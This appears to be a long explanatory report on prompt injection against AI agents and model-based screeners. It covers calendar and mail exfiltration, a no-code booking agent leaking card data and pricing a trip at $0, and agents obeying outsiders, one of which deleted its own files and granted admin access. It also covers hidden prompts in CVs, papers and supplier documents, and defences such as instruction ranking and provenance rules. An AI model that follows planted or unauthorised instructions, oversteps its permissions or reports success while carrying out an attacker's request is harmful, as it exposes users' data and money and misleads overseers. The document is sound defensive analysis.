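The organisation would still have the attacker's email, unless someone had deleted it. It might also have a record of the agent reading the mailbox. Google introduced such a record for Gemini in 2025, with an entry for each time the assistant opens messages on a user's behalf (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025). A similar entry for ChatGPT would show which mail the agent had read, and so what it could have leaked. But the user had asked the agent to read her mail, and the entry would not show what it did next. The full outgoing address would be in the attacker's records, and in OpenAI's if the company kept them.

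The attacker also had more choice of where to send the data. ChatGPT normally loads pictures only from a limited set of trusted sites, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail but believes it would also work through connected file stores, calendars and chat services.

### The fixes

Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw, but Miggo doesn't say what Google changed or when. The example in Miggo's report concerns Saturday 19 July, and 19 July was a Saturday in 2025. If the researchers ran the test around then, it was about a month after Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which said the company was still introducing its detection models.

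That post also said that Google adds reminders to the prompt telling Gemini to keep to the user's task, and removes suspicious links from answers. Google said that EchoLeak's method of leaking data through pictures did not apply to Gemini, which does not display pictures from outside addresses. None of these defences prevents a leak through a calendar event, which needs no link or picture. Asking the user for confirmation could have prevented the leak, but Google's example of a risky action was deleting an event. Creating an event seems harmless because, unlike deletion, it removes nothing from the calendar.

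By April 2026, Google was also describing rules on which tool calls may follow one another. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) groups these rules with confirmation requests and link removal as defences that ordinary software enforces. Engineers can change these defences faster than they can retrain a model. He writes that companies cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Google measures each defence by running simulated attacks with and without it, but his post gives no results.

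Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI stopped the attack after hearing from Radware. Radware does not explain how the fix worked.

Radware advises companies to remove hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal. Radware had a commercial interest in this advice because it was promoting a product for protecting agents at the time. Monitoring is also difficult in practice because the monitor has to see the agent's tool calls, and Deep Research makes those calls on OpenAI's servers. Customers therefore depend on OpenAI to run the monitor or give them access.

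### Separating a wanted event from an unwanted one

If a user asked Gemini to put a summary of Saturday's meetings in her calendar, Gemini would make the same tool call, with the same text, as it did in Miggo's attack. A rule applied only to the finished calendar event therefore can't distinguish a legitimate request from the attack.

The software could allow Gemini to take only the actions a request requires. Checking whether someone is free requires only reading the calendar, so Gemini would be blocked from creating events while it answers. This would have stopped Miggo's attack. It would not help if the user had asked Gemini to book a lunch on Saturday, because Gemini would need to create an event, and planted text could still influence the description it wrote.

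Miggo recommends tracking where data comes from. This would allow a rule that if Gemini opens a private event while handling a request, any event it creates for that request must also be private. Ordinary software could enforce the rule without understanding the text, by checking which events Gemini opened and the new event's visibility setting. The finance manager's colleague would then be unable to read either the original event or the copy.

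The rule is crude because it would also hide the lunch booking if Gemini had seen a private meeting while looking for a free hour. The user could lift the restriction herself, as long as the confirmation request showed her the full description and who could read it. In Miggo's test, a user shown only the title would have been approving what looked like an empty slot.

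## Agents that take a stranger's text as permission

Companies also let agents deal directly with customers, and an agent then has to judge what each customer may see or change. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of a travel-booking agent that the security company's researchers built in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool that lets employees make agents without writing code. The researchers gave the agent a file of invented customers and card numbers. It could create, look up and change bookings and quote prices for extras such as a spa day, all without an employee. In a few typed messages, the researchers got it to disclose other customers' card details and cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

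### The written rule and the permission behind it

The agent had strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to the press release text in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*. But the booking file did not enforce that rule, so the agent could retrieve any record by supplying its number.

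The agent at first refused to list its actions, but it gave a full list after the researchers reworded the request. They then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received the card details in each. The researchers had chosen a lookup action that returns one record, expecting it to limit a customer to one booking at a time. The agent ran the action once for each number and put all the results in one message.

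The price change depended on a different permission. The agent was allowed to edit bookings so that customers could move their dates or add a guest, and that permission also covered the price field.

| What the builders wanted | Where they put the limit | What the software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers see only their own bookings | The agent's written instructions | Reading any booking by its number |
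| Customers see one booking at a time | A lookup action that returns one record | Repeating the action for other numbers |
| Customers change only details such as dates | The builders' purpose in granting edit access | Editing the price as well |

Tenable points out that the request for the card details involved no trick. It was still a direct prompt injection, because the person typing had no authority to ask for strangers' records and the model complied. Websites have long had a similar fault when they show a booking to anyone who types its number into the address bar. The usual fix is to have the software check who has signed in and release only that person's bookings, whatever the page or the agent requests.

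The researchers chose the agent's permissions themselves, so Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* overstated the result when it called it a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's platform. They also don't report how many attempts they needed, and their company sells a product for securing AI systems. The test still shows how easily a builder with no programming background could make the same choices. Someone who ticks a box to let customers change their dates may not realise that it also lets them change prices.

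Whether the company notices such a failure depends on what it checks, because the customer who receives the free trip will not complain. An accountant might spot a booking for $0, but a trip reduced from $1,000 to $850 would look like any other discount.

### How a model infers an exception

Most workplace rules have exceptions. A clerk who must check identity before opening a file may skip the check for a manager, during an audit, or when a colleague has already done it. A stranger can claim such a role, reason or approval in writing. A clerk who doubts the claim can look at a badge or phone the manager, but a language model has only the text in its prompt unless somebody has built it a way to look the person up.

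*AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for when an agent treats text an attacker could have influenced as sufficient justification for an action. Accurate details and sensible reasons do not authorize the action. For example, a valid email address in a relevant document may belong to someone who should not receive the file. An instruction can also sound like part of an audit or a software setup while requiring access that the user's task does not need.

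Models can reject an unsupported claim and still accept weak evidence for it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a developer could answer, and to judge the replies. Claude refused. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted the user as a developer after judging the answers, which came from public information and general engineering knowledge.

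However, the user gained nothing from the accepted identity in these tests. Qwen and Mistral said that the user had no new access, and Llama still refused to give out passwords and server names. The experiment was small and limited to conversation, and none of the models had tools to misuse. Abbas and Xu conclude that an application should never let a model's judgment of who someone is change what that person may do.

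*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with real tools. People who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails, often without giving a reason. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes two more cases from the same two-week exercise. In one, an outsider changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the outsider administrative access. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but it accepted both confirmations from the outsider who had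 requested the reset, so asking for approval protected nobody.

The same weakness appears without an attacker when several people share an assistant. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents that serve two or three people at once, with software that relies on the agent to identify who made each request. Four agents made tool calls that went beyond the speaker's intent or authority in 22% to 72% of episodes, depending on the agent. Between 39% and 62% of the episodes with such a call still counted as successful, so someone who checked only the outcome would have missed the unauthorised step.

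### A friend's request and an attacker's command

If plausibility is what persuades an agent, a modest request from a known person should work better than a dramatic command. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, compared the two in AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks that researchers use to measure prompt injection. They chose ten tasks in which the agent has to read something another person wrote, such as a bill, a calendar event or a shared document. They placed one of three texts in that record:

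1. A "non-author actor instruction" comes from a person in the user's life who did not set the task. The person writes openly under their own name and asks to change one part of the task.
2. An injected instruction is unsigned and asks for an extra action outside the task.
3. AgentDojo's standard attack claims to come from the user, addresses the model by name and asks for an extra action before the real task.

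In one task, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. In the first text, the friend asks for the refund to go to a sister's account. According to the second, the recipient must send a small sum to a stranger's account to release the payment. The third is a request for the same small transfer in the user's name. Gemini 3.8 Flash redirected the refund in two of four runs and never made the small transfer.

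Three models attempted each of the ten tasks four times with each text. The table gives the number of runs, out of 40, in which the agent carried out the request in the text.

| Text placed in the record | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injected instruction | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Instruction from another person | 24 | 34 | 24 |

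A developer who tested these models only with AgentDojo's attack would have found no failures. But the friend's message is still a prompt injection whenever the friend has no authority to change the task, even though nothing in it looks like an attack.

Lia and Dipta found the same order in an experiment much larger than the ten-task one. They tested 16 models in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, including mail, payments and shopping. They built several versions of each of 618 tasks, with the same instruction and the same correct result. One version was clean, others contained a single hazard, and the last contained every hazard that fitted the task. On average, models lost 42.2% of their successes on the clean version when another person's instruction was added, and 9.7% when injected text was added.

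When all the hazards were present, agents acted on the other person's instruction in 46.2% of the runs in which they read it, compared with 19.5% for injected text. In the versions where another person's instruction was the only hazard, the stakes made little difference. Agents followed it in 44.8% of runs when it involved moving money or disclosing a password, and in 45.9% when it involved a reversible change. The sender's relationship to the user also made little difference, with rates ranging from 39% for roommates to 48% for friends, and family and colleagues in between.

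Users would seldom have learned that an agent had followed the injected instruction. Of the runs in which an agent read the instruction, it followed it and reported success in 53.1%. It completed the task as the user had set it in 30.2%, and stopped to say it could not finish in only 1.7%. The remaining runs failed in other ways.

Several features of the experiment affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. The agents were told to act on their own and never ask for confirmation, which ruled out the most sensible response to a friend's change of plan. They were also told to do only what the user explicitly asked, so following the friend broke that rule. But in most of the AppWorld tasks, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages first, and in one case it said the user might have emails about the task. An assistant could reasonably take that as a hint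 that the messages contained updates.

The friend's request comes from a different sender than the injected text, and it changes the task itself rather than adding an unrelated errand. The figures cannot show which difference matters more. Placement also had a large effect, as injected text reduced successes by 3.6% when it appeared in an email and by 24.3% when it appeared in a text message.

A good human assistant might grant some of these requests. The refund in the dinner example is the friend's own money, and many people would send it wherever the friend asked. Other requests are plainly wrong, such as a contact asking the agent to set the user's payment password to one the contact has chosen. The researchers count both as failures because only the user could change the task. Authority is rarely so clear in an office, and an agent that ignored every message from a colleague would be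 of little use.

### Judging the speaker by how the text sounds

A model's software labels each part of a prompt with its source, which developers call a role. The usual roles distinguish the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls, the model's own reasoning and its answers. A web page that the agent opens is labeled as a tool result, and developers train models to use such text as information without obeying it.

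In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of those labels. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes text. They trained it on identical passages of web text placed under each of the five labels, so the probe could learn only how the labels affected the model's internal state.

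They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' words under the tool label. Across four models, the probe rated this text at 76% to 88% for user and never above 20% for tool. If the models went by the label, the ratings should have been close to 0% for user and 100% for tool. As far as the probe could detect, text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, whatever its label.

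The ratings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 variants, some of which stated who was supposedly speaking. The researchers grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe rated the command as user text, measured before the model began its reply. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

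A correlation like this could have another cause, such as some wordings being more persuasive for unrelated reasons. A separate experiment on chat models gives stronger evidence. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning got models to answer harmful requests in 61% of attempts. Rewording the text to keep the argument but remove the imitation cut the success rate to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so the argument itself mattered little.

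The probes covered only four models, all of moderate size, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. In their tests on agents, every model but one followed ordinary planted commands in 2% of attempts or fewer. The researchers think models resist common attacks because they have seen many examples and recognise the pattern, but that a model that works this way can fail when the wording is new.

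This account fits the zeros for AgentDojo's attack. The attack dates from 2024 and follows a fixed format, so developers have had two years to train against it, but nobody has shown that such training explains why the three models resisted it. The zeros also show that claiming to be the user is not enough by itself to deceive a current model.

Role confusion explains the friend's success less well. The friend wrote under their own name and never posed as the user, so the agents may have known who was speaking but misjudged what that person was allowed to decide. A system that labelled every source perfectly would still have this problem, including with instructions from a supplier whose software the agent uses.

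*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested whether labels protect agents that weigh evidence about competing offers, where one company can make claims about another's product. Labelling such a claim as a competitor's opinion made no difference. The agent repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim as if it were fact. The strongest labelling the researchers could devise still left 4.2% of the attack intact, and it harmed legitimate cases more than removing the claims did. The software around the model had to act on the claim's source, because telling the model about it was not enough.

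### Training models on whose instructions come first

The obvious response is to train models more thoroughly on whose instructions outrank whose. OpenAI ranks the system message first, then the developer who built the application, then the user, and tool results last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) turn this ranking into an exact rule in *IH-Challenge*. The model starts with every possible response and keeps those that satisfy the system message, then keeps only those that also satisfy the developer, and so on down the ranking. If a level's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores them.

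To train a model on the rule, the OpenAI researchers wrote simple tasks with a firm instruction at a high level, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model then searched for a lower-level message that would make the first model break the instruction. A short program checked each response, and the first model learned from the result. As the first model improved, the second had to find harder messages. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the first model could not succeed by refusing everything.

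The training worked well by the researchers' own measures. After they applied it to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to its replies. The trained model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, although the attacks in that test were fixed in advance. The side effects were small. Judges comparing its answers with those of an older OpenAI model preferred them 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training, and a score for how well users liked its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

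This gain applies directly to Tenable's test, where the customer's request for other people's bookings contradicted the higher-ranked identity rule. A model that reliably followed the ranking would have refused. At 88.2%, however, human attackers still succeeded in about one case in eight.

The ranking also helps only when instructions openly conflict. Suppose a hotel's agent reads a note in a booking record saying that a manager has waived the cancellation fee, and the hotel's instructions never mention such notes. No higher-ranked instruction contradicts the note, so the rule as written gives the agent no reason to disregard it. Similarly, a customer who types another guest's name and email address is claiming to satisfy the identity rule, not contradicting it, and the model has to decide whether to believe the claim.

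Such cases are difficult to train on. Guo and colleagues left out ambiguous tasks because a program has to be able to mark each response right or wrong. A program can easily check whether a response reveals a secret PIN, but waiving a fee is much harder to mark because the right answer depends on whether the manager really agreed.

Results from newer models suggest that developers have made more progress against planted commands than against plausible requests. In the AppWorld tests, Claude Fable 5.1 followed injected text in 0% of the runs in which it read it, and GPT-6 Astra in 1%. The corresponding rates for another person's instruction were 37% for Fable and 20% for Astra. Lia and Dipta do not report how the companies trained these models, so we cannot tell from the figures how much instruction ranking contributed. Astra's 20% was the lowest rate among the 16 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier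 OpenAI model, had a rate of 57%, so this weakness can be reduced.

Training may not eliminate this failure, because it can't supply facts that are missing from the model's prompt, such as whether the hotel manager approved the waiver. A model can learn to doubt the note, but confirming it requires a record that the note's author could not have written. The software could look for an approval in the manager's own account before the agent changes the fee.

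### Whether the company has to honour what its agent grants

A company may want to withdraw a refund its agent has promised or a price it has confirmed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, partly addresses whether it can. In that case, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information in reply to an honest question, with no prompt injection involved.

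After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

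Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

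The tribunal compensated Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can change an airline's fare rules or make a contract on its behalf. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract but did not supply a copy, so the tribunal never tested that defence.

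The decision also has limited weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a modest extension of older law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not address whether a language model should be treated differently.

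Whether a company is liable when its agent follows an injected instruction probably depends on who wrote the instruction. A customer who manipulated a booking agent into pricing a trip at $0 would struggle to claim negligent misrepresentation, because nobody can reasonably rely on a price they caused the seller's software to show. Moffatt does not settle whether the booking itself would stand, which is a matter of contract law.

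An honest customer is in a stronger position. If a stranger's planted text causes the agent to quote a wrong refund rule, the customer sees an ordinary answer on a company's website, as Moffatt did. The company could argue that a third party had deceived its agent, but the tribunal's reasoning offers little help to a company trying to deny responsibility for its site. The customer would still have to show that the company had been careless. After several years of public warnings about prompt injection, a company that let its agent rewrite refund rules without any other check might find it hard to deny carelessness.

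The people whose card details a booking agent disclosed cannot base a claim on Moffatt, because they did not rely on a statement made to them. They would need another basis, such as privacy law. The ruling also does not divide the loss between the company that ran the agent and the companies that supplied the model or the tool used to build the agent.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada disputed the size of the claim but produced no figures, and the tribunal inferred that any figures the airline had would not have helped its case. A company that wanted to prove a customer had manipulated its agent would need to produce the full conversation and a record of every tool call the agent made.

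## Hidden instructions in documents that a model is asked to judge

An injection can do harm even when the model has no tools or access to secrets. In David C's example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, text hidden in one CV gets the candidate an undeserved interview. This policy bypass is a clearer example of a silent failure than most of the Copilot leaks, because it didn't require a filter or list of permitted sites to fail.

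David C's main advice is to limit what a fooled system can do. This helps less with a CV screener than with an agent that sends mail, because producing a score is the screener's whole job and the employer has no unneeded permission to remove. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A candidate may say where they have worked but may not grade themselves, so an employer could apply the rule by having the model only copy facts into fixed fields and having a separate program that never reads the CV do the scoring, although the candidate could still plant a false fact.

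### What applicants hide in CVs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a person cannot see. Their main detector picked out text that was tiny or matched the background, then used a language model to classify each passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

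The researchers call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. But they also estimate that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, so the true figure could be lower. They found nothing hidden in 100 CVs that the detectors had passed, but if 1% of such CVs contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found commands in 9.5% of the flagged CVs in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, or roughly 140 CVs out of nearly 200,000. The other flagged CVs held lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Applicants were already adding such text in 2019, before screening by language models was common, to influence keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, but it gives the model no instruction and is closer to an ordinary lie on a CV.

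One likely reason, the researchers suggest, is that screening software often sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education before matching it to a job. This sorting tends to drop a hidden command but puts a hidden skill in the skills field, so it offers some protection against planted commands and very little against planted facts.

Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release about the study, that the number of CVs with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, their share of all CVs fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. The number could rise while the share fell because the platform was receiving many more CVs. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, cautions in the release that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

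The study doesn't show that a hidden instruction got anyone an interview. The researchers had no hiring outcomes to examine, and they chose not to test attacks on live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) measured how often attacks changed screening decisions, but used invented CVs. With a full set of filters, 16.7% of the attacks still worked. Separating the CV from the instructions to the model stopped all of them. One group of attacks imitated someone rewording the text to get past the filter, which is different from trying to defeat the separation. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't refute David C, who expects such measures to stop some wordings and fail on others.

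### Prompts hidden in research papers

Academic publishing depends on a similar judgement, in which other researchers review a paper and recommend whether a conference or journal should accept it. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Ten days later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, *Nature* reported its own count of 18 preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two lists may overlap.

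The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type. Some asked the model to write a favourable review or not to mention weaknesses, and one listed the merits to praise. They could work only if a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot. The chatbot would read the hidden sentences and write a favourable review, which the reviewer would submit as their own and the conference would treat as an expert's opinion.

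A Waseda professor defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as a counter to "lazy reviewers", since many conferences forbid the use of AI in reviewing. But a prompt that asks for praise helps the author without exposing reviewers who use AI. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called hidden prompts misconduct if they sought a favourable review, but accepted those that only detect the use of a model. Seeking a favourable review this way was misconduct even though ICML barred its reviewers from using language models to write reviews. ICML argued that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer is not supposed to take bribes.

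Some papers have been withdrawn or rejected because of hidden prompts. A KAIST professor called the prompt in one paper inappropriate and announced that the paper, which was due to be presented at ICML, would be withdrawn. In an article carried by Philosophy News, an anonymous author wrote that a major conference had rejected a submission over a prompt that the author had added without consulting the co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection. The organisers may reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if not every author knew.

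None of these reports shows that a hidden prompt got a paper accepted. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested hidden prompts on 1,000 machine-written reviews of papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Very simple prompts raised the rate at which reviews recommended acceptance to as much as 100%. However, many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without a hidden prompt, so an author would gain little by adding one, and the reviews would be of little use to a conference.

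### Conferences plant text of their own

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML used the same technique on its reviewers in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

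The random choice protects honest reviewers, because hardly anyone would write both phrases by chance. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked each flagged review. They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person nominated as a reviewer on the paper's behalf had broken the ban.

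Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable, since the organisers had authority over how people reviewed papers. The mechanism is the same, though, and the results show that some people submit a model's output after someone else has altered it. In 795 cases, a reviewer who had the whole paper submitted a review containing two phrases that someone else had chosen.

This can't be turned into a rate because, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the method catches only the most careless use, and nobody knows how many reviewers spotted the phrases and deleted them. The phrases were also harmless, so a reviewer who let them through might still have noticed a plainly overgenerous recommendation.

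NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw some of the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word file, as he sometimes does before reviewing. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but changed his mind when he found hidden prompts in a second one. He thinks other papers may have been rejected for the same reason. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper.

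Auer's mistake is understandable, since nothing in the text showed who had added the prompt. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found it in the organisers' copy of her own paper, so a reviewer who saw it could have blamed her.

### Compliance documents with false or missing facts

In industry, the next reader of a model's output may be another program. Companies are starting to use models to turn suppliers' documents into standard records, and the European Union will soon require a digital product passport for nearly every product sold there. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested whether planted instructions could corrupt such records. They chose six tasks:

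- product data for digital passports
- hazard summaries from chemical safety sheets
- maintenance orders
- data from suppliers' quotes
- quality-control reports
- customs classification

The researchers used five invented documents for each task, which they reviewed and corrected for realism. They either hid an instruction at a random place in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. Five models then produced the records, and a program checked each record for signs that the model had followed the instruction. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 73.2% for instructions added to the prompt and 57.0% for those hidden in the document, which is the relevant figure for a dishonest supplier.

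The attacks' success rate depended most on the model. The mean was 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% on Mistral 7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The first three are small models that anyone can download, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the overall rate is weak evidence of the risk to a company that uses a current leading model.

One kind of attack often worked even on Claude. For each of the attacker's aims, the table gives the success rate and a check that ordinary software could run without reading the supplier's document. The researchers did not test these checks.

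| Planted instruction | Success on all models, lowest to highest task | Success on Claude Sonnet 5 | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State something false | 74–97% | 45% | Is the value within a plausible range? |
| Leave something out | 27–78% | 5% | Is every required field filled in? |
| Reveal something confidential | 61–71% | 2% | Does a known secret appear? |
| Use the wrong format | 61–71% | 1% | Does the record follow the format? |
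| Ignore the task instructions | 36–58% | 0% | Does the record contain unexpected text? |

Watson and colleagues suggest that false statements worked best because the planted text resembled a normal correction. The text stated that a figure was wrong and gave another. This fits the AppWorld results, in which recent models resisted obvious injections far better than plausible requests from people they had no reason to obey.

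The 45% may be too high. In one test, Claude noticed an instruction to change a quoted price to $0.01, kept the real price of $11,040 and described the attempt in a field for compliance notes. If the program searched only for the false price, it would have found it in that warning and counted the attack as successful. A warning can also reveal confidential data. In another test, Claude pointed out a confidential reference number that looked out of place, and printed the number in its note.

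The article also lists Claude 4.6 Sonnet among its models but gives results for Claude Sonnet 5, and the design it describes would produce 4,500 attempts, not the 3,000 it reports. The large gaps between models are probably reliable, but small differences are not.

### Why a missing warning is hard to see

Suppose a supplier's safety sheet lists four hazards of a solvent, and planted text makes the model leave the fourth out of its summary. The summary still has a heading, a list of hazards and handling advice. Software can confirm that the list follows the format and isn't empty, but it can't detect that a hazard is missing. A warehouse manager who relies on the summary stores the drums without accounting for the fourth hazard.

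People notice a broken format right away because the receiving program rejects the record or shows an empty column. A false flash point, the temperature at which the solvent's vapour can catch fire, appears on the page, where a chemist might question it. A reader can notice an omission only if they know what the document should contain.

Omission rates varied more between tasks than the rates for any other attack, from 27% for maintenance orders to 78% for quality-control reports. Watson and colleagues think gaps may be easier to notice in some tasks than in others. For example, a maintenance order makes no sense without a machine or a job, but an inspection report that leaves out one defect still makes sense and describes a slightly better product.

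A company could require a separate answer for every hazard, so the model has to write "flammable: no" instead of leaving out the line. Someone could then check that answer against the safety sheet. But the attack would then have to produce a false statement instead of an omission, and attacks of that kind worked most often.

### Medical advice from older models

Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). They used 12 medical situations and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In half the conversations, software added an instruction to the message in which the patient asked for treatment. Some additions used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment sound sensible.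 Others cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a dangerous one.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 altered conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 unaltered ones. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the altered conversations still contained it. The attack did not cause all of these, because by then 10 of the 36 unaltered conversations about opioids also contained a mildly inappropriate recommendation.

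In October 2025, the researchers tried their most dangerous case on three leading models of the time. In it, a pregnant patient with nausea asked for help, and the planted text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the planted text.

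These results are old, as the makers of all six models have since released newer ones. The second test used only 15 altered conversations, all about one drug. The study's breakdown by severity doesn't match its own list of situations, so the overall 94.4% is safer to quote.

The planted text was also part of the patient's own message, as it might be if a malicious browser extension rewrote what the patient typed. The experiment is therefore closer to the links that put an attacker's words into Copilot's prompt box than to a poisoned medical record. Lee and colleagues show how far advice could shift once the model received such text, but not how often an attacker could deliver it or whether anyone would act on the advice.

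No doctors or patients took part. A doctor would reject advice to take thalidomide in pregnancy, but a patient might not know the danger. Both could miss advice that is less obviously harmful. All 45 attempts to promote red ginseng succeeded, including some involving diabetes or high blood pressure, where the likely harm is a delay in proper treatment.

### Does a human check help?

Watson and colleagues recommend careful human review, and Kingery says people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. How much protection human review provides depends on what the reviewer is shown. None of these studies gave people a manipulated summary and counted how many noticed, which is a separate question from how often the attack works.

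Someone who sees only the summary can still catch a broken format, a price of $0.01 or a drug they know to be dangerous, but is unlikely to notice an omitted hazard, a quote of $10,400 where the supplier wrote $11,040, or a score of 82 that should have been 61. Approving the summary may make matters worse, because the next reader will assume that somebody has checked the facts.

A ranked list can also exclude honest candidates. Suppose a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring CVs out of 400. If a candidate uses hidden instructions to get into the top 20, the recruiter may notice their weak experience and reject them, but won't see the honest candidate who was pushed down to 21st place. To find such candidates, the recruiter would have to read some CVs that the model ranked below the cutoff.

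A partial remedy for hidden text is to have the model read a picture of the page instead of the text stored in the file, which removes most of what a person couldn't see. Software can also compare the two versions and treat any difference as a warning. Zhang and colleagues' second detector did this, and about 93% of its flags were correct. It took 25 seconds and cost just over one US cent per CV, while the main detector took little more than a second.

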